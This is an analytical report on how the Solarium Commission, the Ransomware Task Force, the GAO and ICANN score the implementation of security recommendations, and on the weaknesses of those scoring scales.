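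The same freedom allows inconsistent assessments. A recommendation to "Develop and Implement an ICT Industrial Base Strategy", a plan for the industries that make communications technology, appears in both the 2020 report and the supply-chain white paper. The entry for the 2020 report describes it as partially implemented through laws and executive actions, while the entry for the white paper describes it as fully implemented by an executive order. The white paper may have asked for something slightly different, but the entries don't explain why the assessments differ.

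The 2024 review called its 80% score "a testament to the concerted efforts" of the government and Congress, praise that also reflected well on the commission whose ideas had been so widely adopted. But a low score also helps an advocate. Four of the five priorities in the 2025 review ask the government to restore money, staff or a body that it had cut, or to give an office more power, and a record of decline helps to make that case. The lower score in 2025 is therefore only partial evidence of neutrality. A fall recorded in a year when the reviewers approved of the government would have been stronger evidence.

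The best defence of the reviews is that readers can check them, which they couldn't do for much of the 9/11 report card. Each Solarium recommendation has its own paragraph, and more than 240 notes across the document cite laws, budgets and news reports. Readers can easily confirm that a law passed or an office closed. The middle grades are harder to check, because "reported signs of progress" can cover almost anything and CSC 2.0 doesn't publish a second scorer's results. If someone outside the project scored the same 82 items using the same definitions, the number of disagreements would show how much the grades depend on the scorer.

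The link between the commission's recommendations and the progress reported is even looser. Ma says that government policy has sometimes followed the recommendations directly and sometimes only aligned with the commission's framework, and both count as progress on the scale. The office of the national cyber director is strong evidence of the commission's influence, since Congress created it within a year of the recommendation and sitting commissioners were there to push for it. Other entries report routine work, such as FBI operations against ransomware groups, that the bureau would probably have carried out anyway.

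None of this shows whether the country became safer. In 2024, when the score was at its highest, Chinese hackers broke into American telecommunications companies in the campaign known as Salt Typhoon, and major providers learned of it from the media before federal agencies alerted them. Montgomery said in late 2025 that the country's critical infrastructure was insecure when the commission began and still was. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law similarly asked whether the many new offices and strategies "that check the boxes" had been enough. For a few recommendations, the review does include evidence of what agencies did after implementation. CISA, for example, used a power that the commission had recommended to contact more than 3,000 organisations and help them take vulnerable industrial equipment off the internet. Figures like this would show which of the 29 implemented recommendations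 had made a difference, but most entries have none.

No one has to respond to a bad grade, either. The duty to review progress each year fell on the commission, and CSC 2.0 cannot summon officials. King could at least raise the State Department's reorganisation with the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, who as a senator had supported the law on the bureau. According to Montgomery, House Republicans were by then drafting legislation to match what the administration had already done.

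Montgomery thought good and bad grades were equally likely in 2026, because the staffing upheaval was over and CISA would have money to hire. FDD published its last review on 22 October 2025, and no new one seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A 2026 score would help show whether the 2025 score reflected an unusually rough change of government or the start of a longer decline.

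## The Ransomware Task Force's progress reports

Unlike the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which began as a government body, the Ransomware Task Force was private from the start. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, set it up in December 2020. Criminals had spent much of the pandemic attacking hospitals and local governments with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. The institute brought together more than 60 public and private partners, with experts from industry, law enforcement, cyber insurance and civil society. The American, Canadian and British governments also took part.

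On 29 April 2021 the task force published 48 recommendations under four goals: deter attacks, disrupt the criminals' business, help organisations prepare, and respond better when an attack succeeds. It gave each one a lead and a timeline. For example, the White House was to set up a working group on ransomware immediately, while the Department of Homeland Security and Congress had six to twelve months to open security grants to cyber projects. No timeline ran beyond two years, so every item should have been finished or under way by spring 2023.

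### A scale with no final step

The institute itself has scored the list, starting with *The Ransomware Task Force* (2022), which sorted the items into "no known action", "preliminary action noted" and "tangible action underway". A year later the institute renamed the top category "significant action underway". Neither version of the scale has a category for completed work.

In *Gaining Ground* (2023), the institute explained that some recommendations cannot be classed as simply complete or incomplete. One is for government and industry to run a "sustained, aggressive" campaign against ransomware, which has no natural end. The institute added that governments do some of the work in secret, so outsiders may never know how far it has progressed.

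This is a good reason not to mark a campaign as finished, but many of the other items can be completed, such as creating a standard form for reporting attacks. With only three steps, a form that every agency uses would get the same mark as one that a ministry was still testing. The institute could have added a fourth step for items that can be completed.

The top step is also loosely defined. *Gaining Ground* does not define it beyond remarking that significant progress includes "legislation and policy adoption", so a law could count before anyone had carried it out. The institute did not score the items against its own timelines, so readers in 2023 could not see how many were late. Its 2026 chart leaves out the leads and timelines and has a column for recent changes instead.

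### Four sets of scores

| Status | May 2022 | May 2023 | April 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant action underway ("tangible" in 2022) | 12 (25%) | 24 (50%) | 24 (50%) | 24 (50%) |
| Preliminary action noted | 29 (60%) | 20 (42%) | 20 (42%) | 20 (42%) |
| No known action | 7 (15%) | 4 (8%) | 4 (8%) | 4 (8%) |
| **Some action** | **41 (85%)** | **44 (92%)** | **44 (92%)** | **44 (92%)** |

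Phil Reiner, the institute's chief executive, told an audience on 20 May 2022 that 88% of the recommendations had seen some implementation, according to Government Technology's *How Far Have We Come Against Ransomware in the Past Year?* That would be 42 items, but the institute's 2022 report counts 41 in both its text and its main chart, so 85% is the better figure. The report's separate charts for the four goals add up to 43 items, or 90%. All the versions put 12 items at the top step. They differ only on whether one or two items had seen a little action or none, which is the hardest distinction to make on this scale.

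The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the number of recommendations at the top step doubled. Some of the increase reflected real progress, since governments had sanctioned criminal groups and shut down services that laundered ransoms. But we can't tell how much of it came from a change in scoring, because the top step had a new name and the institute said that in 2023 it had begun evaluating recommendations whose outcomes were harder to measure.

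The totals have not changed since. In *Doubling Down* (2024), the institute said the remaining 24 items were harder and that many would need US legislation. The next scores came two years later, when Megan Stifel of the institute testified to two subcommittees of the House homeland security committee. Stifel (2026) reported in *The Ransomware Task Force Report at Five Years* that four items had changed status by then, but two had risen and two had fallen.

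Two items rose, one because a consortium of insurers was making claims data easier to understand, and the other because governments were regularly using their maps of the criminal networks to plan takedowns and sanctions. Two items fell. One fell after federal funding lapsed for state and local cybersecurity grants, a programme that had started with $1 billion. The other fell after a network for sharing reports of attacks, which the task force had tried to build, stopped operating.

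Better insurance data therefore offset the loss of a large grant programme, leaving the total unchanged. Stifel told the subcommittees that two items had fallen back, the first time the institute had seen this happen. She named only the grant programme, but the institute's item-by-item table shows which other item fell. Anyone who saw only the chart, with its 24, 20 and 4, would have concluded that nothing had changed in two years.

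The scorers were stricter with the insurers' consortium than with the defunct network. American insurers announced the consortium, CyberAcuView, in June 2021, and the institute cited it as progress in 2022, but it did not reach the top step until it had shown some practical use. The defunct network dropped only to "preliminary action". The evidence for keeping it there was an initiative to compare reporting rules, which American and European officials had announced before the 2024 assessment. "No known action" would have been at least as reasonable, and the number of items with some action would then have fallen for the first time.

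The institute's accounts of one item are hard to reconcile. The task force wanted emergency powers for responding to ransomware, and in 2022 the institute noted that an infrastructure law of November 2021 had created them. In 2023 it wrote that there had been "no known progress" on the same item. In 2024 it again described the powers as law, but said no one appeared to have used them, even during incidents that might have qualified. The law also set aside $100 million for such emergencies, which the institute thought had probably not been spent. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would have moved all of the money into CISA's ordinary budget.

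### One law under different scoring rules

The incident-reporting law of 2022, CIRCIA, bears on at least four of the task force's recommendations.

| What the task force recommended | What the law provides | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a joint federal task force on ransomware | Creates one | CISA announced its launch in May 2022 |
| Encourage victims to report attacks | Makes reporting compulsory for many critical infrastructure companies | Reporting is still voluntary for them |
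| Create a standard format for reports | Leaves the details to a CISA rule | No final rule by 10 November 2026 |
| Require notice of a ransom before it is paid | Requires notice within 24 hours after payment | No final rule by 10 November 2026 |

A scorer who counts laws passed could give credit for all four items because of CIRCIA, perhaps with half marks for the last. A scorer who counts working systems would give credit for the joint task force and possibly for part of the second item, because CISA and the FBI accept voluntary reports. The Solarium assessment counts laws passed and lists its own recommendation as implemented.

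The task force's scorers came closer to the second approach. Stifel described the law as "stalled" more than four years after Congress passed it, and listed the last three items in the table as awaiting government action. None of the three had reached the top step by 2024 or by 2026. Both ratings of the law are accurate, because the commission had asked for legislation and the task force had asked for results the legislation was meant to produce.

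In July 2026, after Stifel testified, officials expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media, which attributed part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA missed that date too, and the White House was still reviewing the rule in November. The final version may cover fewer companies than the draft, since many commenters asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden, as Mascellino reported.

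Even a final rule would not satisfy the last recommendation in the table, because the task force wanted victims to tell the government about a ransom before paying it. Investigators could then act before the criminals moved the money, for instance by asking a cryptocurrency exchange to freeze it. A report filed the day after payment helps with statistics and later investigations but may come too late for that. If CISA finishes the rule, a scorer could therefore mark the law as working and still leave this recommendation open.

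### Did ransomware get any better?

The scores rose fastest while the best-known measures of ransomware mostly got worse. The figures below come from companies and agencies that the institute cites in its reports.

| Year | Items at the top step | Attacks | Ransom payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not yet scored | 2,686, up from 1,474 in 2020 (CrowdStrike, a security company) | At least $602 million, up 70% (Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency) |
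| 2022 | 12 | Sources disagreed on the direction | Lower than in 2021 |
| 2023 | 24 | Reports to the FBI up 18% | More than $1 billion, a record |

Chainalysis put 2024 payments at about $814 million, roughly a third less than in 2023, but the task force's scores did not change that year. The scores have not tracked either rises or falls in payments.

The share of victims who pay has changed the most. Coveware, a company that handles ransom negotiations, found that 85% of victims paid in early 2019 and 37% in late 2022. Stifel referred to "record-low ransom rates" in 2026. The decline began two years before the task force reported, so its recommendations can at most have contributed to it. In 2023, the institute suggested that sanctions and better security might explain the decline, but added that the figures might instead reflect underreporting.

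Criminals can earn more even when a smaller share of victims pay, because their income is the number of attacks multiplied by that share and by the average payment. In an invented example, 1,000 attacks in which 85% of victims pay $100,000 each bring in $85 million. If there are 2,500 attacks and only 37% of victims pay, but the average payment rises to $400,000, they bring in $370 million. Something similar was happening in late 2022, when the average payment reported by Coveware rose by 58% in a single quarter, to $408,644.

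The sources also count different things. Security companies watch the sites where criminals publish stolen data, while police and insurers depend on victims who come forward. In 2022 security companies saw attacks rising, while police and insurers saw them slowing or falling. Two years later the institute said that without a solid baseline it was "nearly impossible to draw accurate conclusions" about the trend. CIRCIA is supposed to supply much of that baseline for the United States, so the stalled recommendations are the ones that would make it easier to judge the others.

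Stifel claimed that carrying out the recommendations had had "a significant impact on the ransomware ecosystem". Her main example was that criminals had turned to extortion without encryption, in which they steal data and threaten to publish it. CrowdStrike did record such a shift, with 20% fewer data theft and extortion campaigns using ransomware in 2022. In 2024 the institute had given a plausible cause, that more organisations kept backups and could refuse to pay for a decryption key. Better preparation was one of the task force's four goals.

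However, it is unclear how many organisations kept backups because of the task force's recommendations, and *Doubling Down* says that most were still largely unprepared for common attacks. Extortion with stolen data still harms victims. The 2026 progress document gives no figures for attacks or payments to support the claim.

Police operations are a stronger candidate, because the task force had called for international action against the gangs and the number of operations grew. Their effects were often brief. American authorities disrupted the group known as ALPHV or Blackcat in December 2023, but a re-formed version later attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims. In February 2024 British and American police seized the websites of LockBit, another prolific group, which soon announced that it had resumed operations.

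### The week after publication

On 7 May 2021, eight days after the task force published its report, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline. The company shut its fuel pipeline for six days, and the federal government issued an emergency declaration covering 17 states and Washington, D.C. Other attacks hit Ireland's health service on 14 May and JBS, the world's largest meat processor, on 30 May. By the end of June, President Biden had raised ransomware with President Putin, and the G7 governments had promised to act together against it.

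Much of what the institute later scored as progress happened in those months, and the fuel shortages probably influenced governments at least as much as the report did. The federal government had also started work on ransomware before either the report or the shortages. The Department of Homeland Security began a "ransomware sprint" in March 2021, and the Justice Department launched its own ransomware task force in early April. The Justice Department was therefore already making ransomware a priority for prosecutors when the report recommended it, although officials raised its priority again in June.

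The text of CIRCIA is better evidence of influence. The task force had proposed a federal Joint Ransomware Task Force to run "an ongoing, nationwide campaign against ransomware" and pursue international cooperation. The law created a body with the same name and almost the same description of its job. Congress would probably have done something about ransomware after Colonial Pipeline, but it is unlikely to have arrived at that wording independently. But the idea may not have started with the task force, since government officials had helped to write its report. By May 2022 one of the task force's co-chairs, Kemba Walden, was also the principal deputy national cyber director.

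The claim is weaker for the emergency fund. Stifel told Congress that lawmakers had authorised the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in response to the task force's recommendations. But the Solarium Commission had proposed a fund with the same name in March 2020, more than a year before the task force reported. The commission had already asked for an incident-reporting law too. Both groups can fairly list these measures as progress, but adding up their scorecards would count the same laws twice.

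It seems most likely that the attacks created the demand for action and the task force influenced some of the details. The task force had a list ready when governments wanted one, much as the Hart-Rudman Commission had a plan for a homeland security agency before September 2001. It made a real contribution to the design of a few measures, but the scorecard counts all 48 items equally, whether or not the task force influenced them.

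Because the grant programme lapsed, researchers could test one recommendation more directly. They could compare local governments that had finished grant-funded security work with similar ones still waiting for money, and see which suffered more successful attacks afterwards. The comparison would need care, because better-run governments may also have won grants sooner. But it would show whether the money had protected anyone, which the item's move from "significant" to "preliminary" does not.

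## How the US Government Accountability Office follows up its recommendations

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) can ask an agency for its records, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology had to score the ransomware recommendations from outside government and could not tell how much agencies were doing in secret. The GAO has worked for Congress since 1921 and has about 3,500 staff. It costs roughly $940 million a year, while the Solarium Commission started work with about $4 million. The GAO does most of its reviews because a law requires them or a committee of Congress requests them. Its *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, counts 1,833 new recommendations. The GAO made another 1,173 the following year.

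GAO's auditors write these recommendations themselves rather than through a multi-stakeholder process, and GAO, like CSC 2.0, scores its own list. But its follow-up has more steps than that of any commission or task force described so far, and some of those steps are required by law.

### How a recommendation is opened and closed

On 19 November 2026 the GAO published an audit of how the government protects food and agriculture from cyberattacks. Each of its five recommendations begins with the post of the official who should act. One is that the Secretary of Agriculture should ensure that the department's homeland security office shares threat information with CISA. The GAO's *Information Security*, a public listing of open recommendations, shows who has to act on each one and its status.

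GAO auditors normally send the agency a draft before they publish, and they record whether it agrees. In September 2026 they noted beside a recommendation on networked devices that the White House budget office had not responded to the draft. Federal law gives the head of the agency 180 days after publication to tell congressional committees in writing what the agency has done. Another law requires agencies to list every public recommendation that has been open for more than a year in the papers supporting their budget request. The US health department's *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* lists 767 recommendations from the GAO and the department's own inspector general.

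All of these are self-reports, and the GAO's auditors confirm what an agency did before they close a recommendation. In October 2021, for example, they reported that the Department of Labor had not fully assessed the risk of fraud in unemployment insurance. They recorded an improvement in fiscal year 2025, after confirming that the department had assessed the risks, decided how much risk it would tolerate, examined its controls and written up the results.

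The auditors close a recommendation as implemented once they have checked that the agency acted on it. They can also close it as not implemented, if the agency refuses to act and they see no prospect of change, or as no longer valid, if changed circumstances have made it irrelevant. The health department reported 26 recommendations closed without action in fiscal year 2025, because it had disagreed with them or they were out of date. An agency can therefore sometimes avoid acting on a recommendation until it is closed, but the record shows that it did not act.

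The scale gives little credit for partial work. Kshemendra Paul, who has been an assistant inspector general and an official whose programme the GAO was monitoring, observes in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* (2026) that oversight bodies generally count only full implementation. This rule makes the scores harder to inflate than those of the Ransomware Task Force, whose top step was "significant action underway". But an agency four years into a difficult reform looks the same as one that has done nothing, unless the reader opens the entry.

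### The priority letters

Since 2015 the GAO has also written to department heads about the recommendations it considers most important, such as those that could save large sums or fix a serious weakness. It sent 31 of these letters in fiscal year 2025. The letters are public, and the relevant congressional committees get copies.

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter of 20 July to the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, reports how the department's list of priority recommendations changed. The department had 39 in May 2025. Over the next 14 months it implemented five, and GAO closed two that were no longer valid and added seven, which brought the total back to 39. Unlike the Ransomware Task Force's chart, whose totals also stayed the same, the letter reports the additions and removals.

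At a rate of five priority recommendations every 14 months, the department would need about nine years to clear its list of 39, even if the GAO added none. However, it had implemented 86% of the recommendations the GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. The priority items are a small part of the 507 recommendations open in public reports, so the overall rate is a poor measure of progress on the ones that matter most. One of the letter's examples is CISA's guidance on how agencies should work together to protect industrial control equipment, where the GAO had asked for better cooperation in March 2024.

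A priority list can also shrink for reasons other than implementation. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) for the Defense Department reports that the list fell from 79 items to 53. The department implemented 17 recommendations, while GAO removed the priority status of another 16 and added seven new items. The drop of 26 therefore overstates how many the department implemented.

### Leaving the High-Risk List

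The GAO keeps a separate list of government operations that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need major reform. It updates the list every two years, and rates each area on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the auditors look for |
|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Senior officials support the work |
| Capacity | The agency has the people and money to do it |
| Action plan | A plan identifies the causes and the steps to fix them |
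| Monitoring | The agency checks whether the steps are working |
| Demonstrated progress | The agency can show that the problem is shrinking |

An area must meet all five criteria to leave the list. The last criterion comes closest to measuring outcomes, because an agency cannot meet it just by writing a plan and setting up a new office. Agencies had carried out roughly 3,700 of the GAO's cybersecurity recommendations by early 2026, but cybersecurity was still on the list, where it has been since 1997. The GAO widened the entry to cover critical infrastructure in 2003 and personal data in 2015.

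The GAO does remove areas from its High-Risk List. It added the sharing of terrorism information in 2005, while the 9/11 commissioners were grading the government on the same subject, and removed it in 2017. Paul, who led that work across the government, helped get it removed. During those 12 years, agencies had a published standard to meet, which the commissioners' letter grades did not provide.

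### A rate that changed its window

The GAO's main measure is the share of recommendations that agencies have implemented after a fixed number of years. This period was four years until fiscal year 2024 and has been five since.

| Fiscal year reported | Year the recommendations were made | Years allowed | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 | 70% |
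| 2025 | 2020 | 5 | 77% |
| 2026 | 2021 | 5 | 78% |

The last four-year rate was 70%, and the latest five-year rate is 78%, according to the GAO's summary of its 2026 results. Neither reached the 80% target, and going by older GAO figures, no annual rate has reached it since at least 2015.

The apparent recovery from 70% to 77% compares the same recommendations, those made in 2020, after four years and after five. The GAO explained that agencies kept working in the fifth year, which had historically added about four percentage points. The 2020 group gained seven, so agencies did close more than usual. But the GAO's annual results no longer give a four-year rate, so readers cannot tell whether that rate, which had fallen from 77% to 70%, kept falling for the 2021 group. Publishing both rates for a few years would have answered that. The GAO also kept the target at 80% when it gave agencies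 the extra year, which made the target easier to reach.

The GAO uses a stricter denominator. It divides by all the recommendations it made in a year, so those an agency refused lower the rate.

### Why the cybersecurity totals disagree

Journalists and officials quote very different numbers for the GAO's cybersecurity recommendations since 2010.

| Date | Total | Result | What the figure covers |
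|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 335 | 190 not implemented | Public reports on strategy and oversight only |
| May 2024 | 1,610 | 1,043 implemented (65%) | Public reports on all four cybersecurity areas |
| August 2025 | 4,310 | 515 open | All cybersecurity recommendations |
| February 2026 | Over 4,400 | More than 730 not fully implemented | All cybersecurity recommendations |
| April 2026 | About 4,000 | About 3,300 acted on | Rounded figures in a blog post |

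SecurityWeek's headline *Majority of GAO’s Cybersecurity Recommendations Not Implemented by Federal Agencies* was misleading because it was based on the smallest total, which covered only the 335 recommendations on a comprehensive cybersecurity strategy, as the article itself explained. Across all four areas, agencies had implemented almost two-thirds of the recommendations, according to the GAO's *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation* (2024).

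The gap between 1,610 and more than 4,000 comes mainly from recommendations that the GAO does not publish, because they describe weaknesses an attacker could use. In January 2026 the State Department's chief information officer had 95 open recommendations, and GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) classes 71 of them as sensitive. One review of the department's security produced hundreds, according to a GAO blog post (2026). Agencies have probably finished a larger share of the sensitive recommendations than of the public ones, since the completion rate is higher for the full list than for the public list, but outsiders cannot check this.

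The GAO counted more than 730 unimplemented recommendations in February 2026, over 200 more than the 515 it had counted six months earlier. It had not made enough new recommendations in between to explain the increase. The most likely reason is that the 515 included only recommendations that were still "open", while the later figure also included some that the auditors had closed without action. The GAO gives no explanation alongside either number. Until it does, the February figure is safer to quote, because an agency that refuses a recommendation has not implemented it.

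### Auditing other people's plans

The GAO is not a strictly independent auditor of its own recommendations, because it wrote them. It has also audited plans that other people wrote, and it has no stake in those plans scoring well.

In May 2009 the Obama administration published its Cyberspace Policy Review, with 24 recommendations for the near and medium term. In October 2010 the GAO reported that the government had fully implemented two of them, by appointing a cybersecurity coordinator and a privacy official to the National Security Council staff, and had partially implemented the other 22.

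Because 22 of the 24 items fell into one category, the ratings did little to separate progress from delay. The auditors' other findings were more useful because they showed why the work was slow and what would speed it up. Agencies had no milestones or plans for 16 of the 22, and officials said nobody had assigned them responsibilities, partly because the coordinator's post had been vacant for seven months. A private group scoring the same list from press releases would probably have found the two appointments and missed the rest, since a missing plan leaves no public record.

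The GAO has also examined whether national strategies make it possible to measure success. In 2020 it found that the 2018 cyber strategy and its implementation plan covered only three of the six characteristics it looks for in such strategies. It recommended adding goals, performance measures and information on resources. The Biden administration replaced that strategy in March 2023. In February 2024 the GAO reported that the new strategy and its plan still lacked a full set of outcome-oriented measures, and that the plan also lacked full cost estimates.

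GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office proposed by the Solarium Commission, fix both gaps. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to the new director, Sean Cairncross, records the office's replies. The office partly agreed with the recommendation on measures, and officials said in August 2025 that they would include measures in the 2026 update of the plan. It refused to produce cost estimates, arguing that budget rules bar agencies from disclosing future spending plans. On a third recommendation, to lead a national strategy against the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption, it took no position, pending the new director's decision.

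The Solarium scale has no category for a deliberate refusal. The GAO's letter reports the refusal, the reason for it and the auditors' reply that agencies cannot manage a programme well without knowing its cost. A reader who finds the budget rules convincing can side with the office. The recommendation still stays open, so disagreement lowers the implementation rate.

Paul reports that agencies sometimes formally accept a recommendation with no plan to carry it out. An agency's agreement is therefore weak evidence that it will act, and it matters less than the auditors' refusal to close a recommendation on a promise alone.

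### What Congress does with the findings

The GAO cannot order an agency to act. Eighteen months after it asked the cyber director's office for cost estimates, the office had faced no visible penalty for refusing to provide them. The GAO relies on Congress, which can write a recommendation into law, hold a hearing or withhold money. A December 2022 law requires the GAO to suggest such steps for its priority recommendations.

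Congress sometimes acts on the GAO's findings. In May 2024 the GAO reported that the Navy had started building a new class of frigate before finishing the design. That July it gave congressional staff an assessment of the Navy's plan to buy a seventh ship, and in March 2025 Congress cut the programme's budget request by just over $1 billion, the price of one ship. The Navy had to answer to Congress, and an observer can trace the cut to the GAO's finding. None of the scorecards in the earlier cases had as clear an effect. But Congress could do this because a ship has a line in the budget, and it is harder to withhold money over missing guidance from CISA.

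The GAO also makes looser claims of influence, such as that Congress put more than 60 directives "consistent with" its work into the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026. Some of these may have originated with the auditors, and others may be ideas that legislators already had. The Solarium review counts alignment in the same way.

The link to Congress also seems to be weakening. Committees asked GAO executives to testify 46 times in fiscal year 2025, about half the target of 90, and 47 times the year after. The four-year average fell from 88 in 2020 to 59 in 2025, and the GAO attributes the shortfall partly to committees holding fewer hearings. Paul found that hearings, legal mandates and conditions on funding motivate agencies to act, but that Congress now pays less attention to oversight. That inattention could be expensive, since GAO officials estimated in their yearly report on duplicated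 programmes that acting on their new and past open recommendations could save more than $100 billion, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog recommends nearly 100 ways for agencies to save tens of billions* (2026).

### Easy recommendations and hard ones

An audit office with a target for getting its recommendations implemented has a reason to recommend things that agencies will do. Paul found that clear recommendations are easier to close and those covering several problems at once are hard to close. This supports precise wording, but it could also tempt auditors to ask for a document instead of a change. A November 2026 audit of zero trust, a security approach in which systems keep checking users instead of trusting anyone already inside the network, made 40 recommendations. Several of them ask a department to document something or update a plan. *Congress Should Reform the Government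 Accountability Office for the Twenty-First Century*, by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that some people question whether the GAO is too cautious.

The May 2024 figures show which kinds of work agencies finish.

| Cybersecurity area | Public recommendations since 2010 | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Securing federal systems | 839 | 618 (74%) |
| National strategy and oversight | 396 | 226 (57%) |
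| Protecting privacy and sensitive data | 249 | 137 (55%) |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | 126 | 62 (49%) |

Agencies carried out the largest share of recommendations on their own computer systems, which they control, and the smallest share on critical infrastructure, which companies and local governments mostly run. Over half of all the recommendations concern agencies' own systems, so the combined rate of 65% is weighted towards the work that agencies find easiest. This concentration may reflect the auditors' role, which is to audit federal agencies, rather than a preference for recommendations that are easy to carry out.

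Carrying out recommendations did not ensure that agencies were secure. In January 2024 the GAO reported that inspectors general had judged the security programmes of 15 of 23 civilian agencies ineffective. In each year from 2017 to 2022, no more than eight of the 23 were rated effective. The agencies might have been less secure without the audits, and new weaknesses appear as old ones are fixed. But the 74% figure would have been a very misleading measure of their security.

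There are good reasons to doubt that the GAO games its rate. It has missed the target every year, it keeps pressing recommendations that agencies have refused, and its priority letters draw attention to the items most likely to make the rate look bad. The auditors sometimes also measure what happened after an agency acted. In July 2025 they found that the stronger checks they had recommended in 2021 for a pandemic loan programme had saved $16.6 billion by turning away ineligible or fraudulent applicants. Outcomes in cybersecurity are seldom as easy to measure as money saved.

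### Five years is a long time in security

The GAO's standard follow-up window is now longer than a presidential term, and attackers change their methods in much less time. Paul says that recommendations stay open partly because findings arrive late, and suggests shorter and interim reports. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that agencies acted less promptly between 2019 and 2024, which fits the fall in the four-year implementation rate from 77% to 70%.

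Part of the delay is outside the auditors' control. The GAO says it had repeatedly raised concerns about risks like those behind the Colonial Pipeline attack before it happened. It says implementation has slowed because problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies. Paul adds that agencies lack the resources to carry out every recommendation and that work stalls when leaders change.

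The auditors can also save time by telling an agency about a weakness before the report comes out. They did this during their review of the State Department, and officials began fixing many of the problems straight away. Early notice works better for technical faults than for reforms that need a new law or the cooperation of several departments.

The public entries for the November 2026 recommendations name an official but give no deadline, so readers cannot tell when a recommendation is overdue. In 2024, Congress told the GAO to try setting timeframes on new recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO During Its Leadership Transition* urges legislators to ask what became of that pilot. If each recommendation had a deadline, the GAO could report after six months how many urgent fixes were overdue, instead of waiting five years for the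 implementation rate.

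## ICANN's two security reviews

The GAO's auditors decide for themselves whether an agency has carried out a recommendation. At ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, staff report on their own progress and a team of volunteers checks their reports years later. The first time a team did this for security, it disagreed almost completely with the staff.

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. ICANN has contracts with registries, which run endings such as .org, and with registrars, which sell names to the public. A board governs the organisation and paid staff run it. Groups representing businesses, governments, technical experts and ordinary users advise the board and help write ICANN's policies.

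In 2009 ICANN signed an agreement with the US Department of Commerce that committed it to regular reviews of its work, and in May 2016 it moved that duty into its bylaws, according to ICANN (2024). One of the four reviews covers "security, stability and resiliency", or SSR. The second SSR team reproduced the bylaw in an ICANN slide presentation, *Second Security, Stability, and Resiliency Review Team (SSR2)*. The bylaw requires each team to assess how far ICANN has implemented the previous team's recommendations and whether doing so "has resulted in the intended effect". The Solarium Commission's yearly duty covered only implementation.

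### Twenty-eight implemented, or none

The first review, SSR1, produced 28 recommendations. In 2012 the board called them "feasible and implementable", accepted all of them unanimously and told the staff to carry them out. The staff later reported them as fully implemented.

The second team, SSR2, had 17 members, two of them from ICANN's board. It finished its assessment at the end of 2018, and its verdicts, set out in ICANN's *Preamble for SSR1 Recommendations*, were very different. It judged 26 recommendations partly implemented, two not implemented and none fully implemented. The team had no right to inspect ICANN's internal workings, so it relied on staff briefings, interviews and documents. For each recommendation it asked what the staff had done, whether they had done everything required, whether it had worked and whether the recommendation was still relevant.

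Both sides could defend their answer on the first recommendation, which asked ICANN to publish "a single, clear and consistent statement" of its security role and to seek public feedback on it. The staff invited comments on a draft between May and September 2012, revised it that October and posted it on the website. The team agreed that the statement existed and that the community had reviewed it. But ICANN's contracts with registries defined "security" and "stability" differently, so the team marked the recommendation as partly implemented. In the team's 2018 working file, which ICANN also published, the staff responded to a question about this. They said that different departments handled different parts of the subject and couldn't always see each other's work, but that ICANN made its "Best Effort" and felt it had been consistent.

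That verdict was harsh, because the third recommendation separately asked for consistent terms in all of ICANN's materials. The team used the mismatch in the contracts as evidence against the first, second and third recommendations, but a scorer who followed the wording closely could have passed the first and failed the third. The evidence against the third was also stronger. The staff had promised to keep adding security terms to a public glossary, but the team found that nobody had updated it since February 2014 and that it did not mention ICANN's security role.

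The team had its strongest case on the fourth recommendation, which was to provide a single place where people could find out how ICANN works with other organisations on security. The staff reported it as fully implemented on 31 December 2016, but did not publish the main document until January 2017. The document listed every organisation with which ICANN had ever had a formal relationship. Many entries carried a note that the underlying agreement could not be found online, or listed the security part of the relationship as "unknown". The staff told the team that they revised the document periodically, but in answer to the next question said they had no established process for updating it. They also said that some relationships were too sensitive to disclose. The team accepted that ICANN might leave details out of the public version but wanted it to keep them on file. This looks like box-ticking,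 since the document existed but readers still could not learn from it how ICANN works with other organisations on security.

The team and the staff disagreed most about the ninth recommendation, which dealt with security management systems and certificates. The team considered it not implemented. When the team published its draft report in 2020, the staff replied that they considered it already implemented and asked the team to explain what problem remained and how to measure success.

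### Why the verdicts were hard to defend

The staff's question about measurement was fair. The team itself complained that the SSR1 recommendations were too general to measure and that it and the staff had sometimes interpreted their wording differently. It also criticised the staff's documents for lacking targets and implementation plans. Without targets, the staff could always say they had done enough while the team could still find something unfinished. Because 26 of the 28 items were in the same category, the scores also did little to show which mattered most. The GAO's ratings of the 2009 cyberspace review had the same weakness.

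The second recommendation shows how much the assessment depended on the reader. It called for regular reviews of ICANN's statement of its security role but did not specify who should carry them out. In the 2018 working file, one answer on whether the recommendation had achieved its intended effect began with "Yes" and then added that it was unclear whose job the review was. In the later version, the team called the implementation incomplete, mainly because ICANN had no clear framework for community input that the community had agreed on. The team also noted that the public had not had a chance to comment specifically on the statement since 2013.

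The draft report attracted 371 public comments. One of the main objections in the responses that ICANN published came from the Security and Stability Advisory Committee, a group of technical experts that advises the board. It asked for "a more thorough clarification of the reasons" why the team considered the old recommendations unfinished. The committee was not hostile to the team, since the team's chair, Russ Housley, was one of the committee's two representatives on it. The board, the staff and the committee that represents governments made similar requests.

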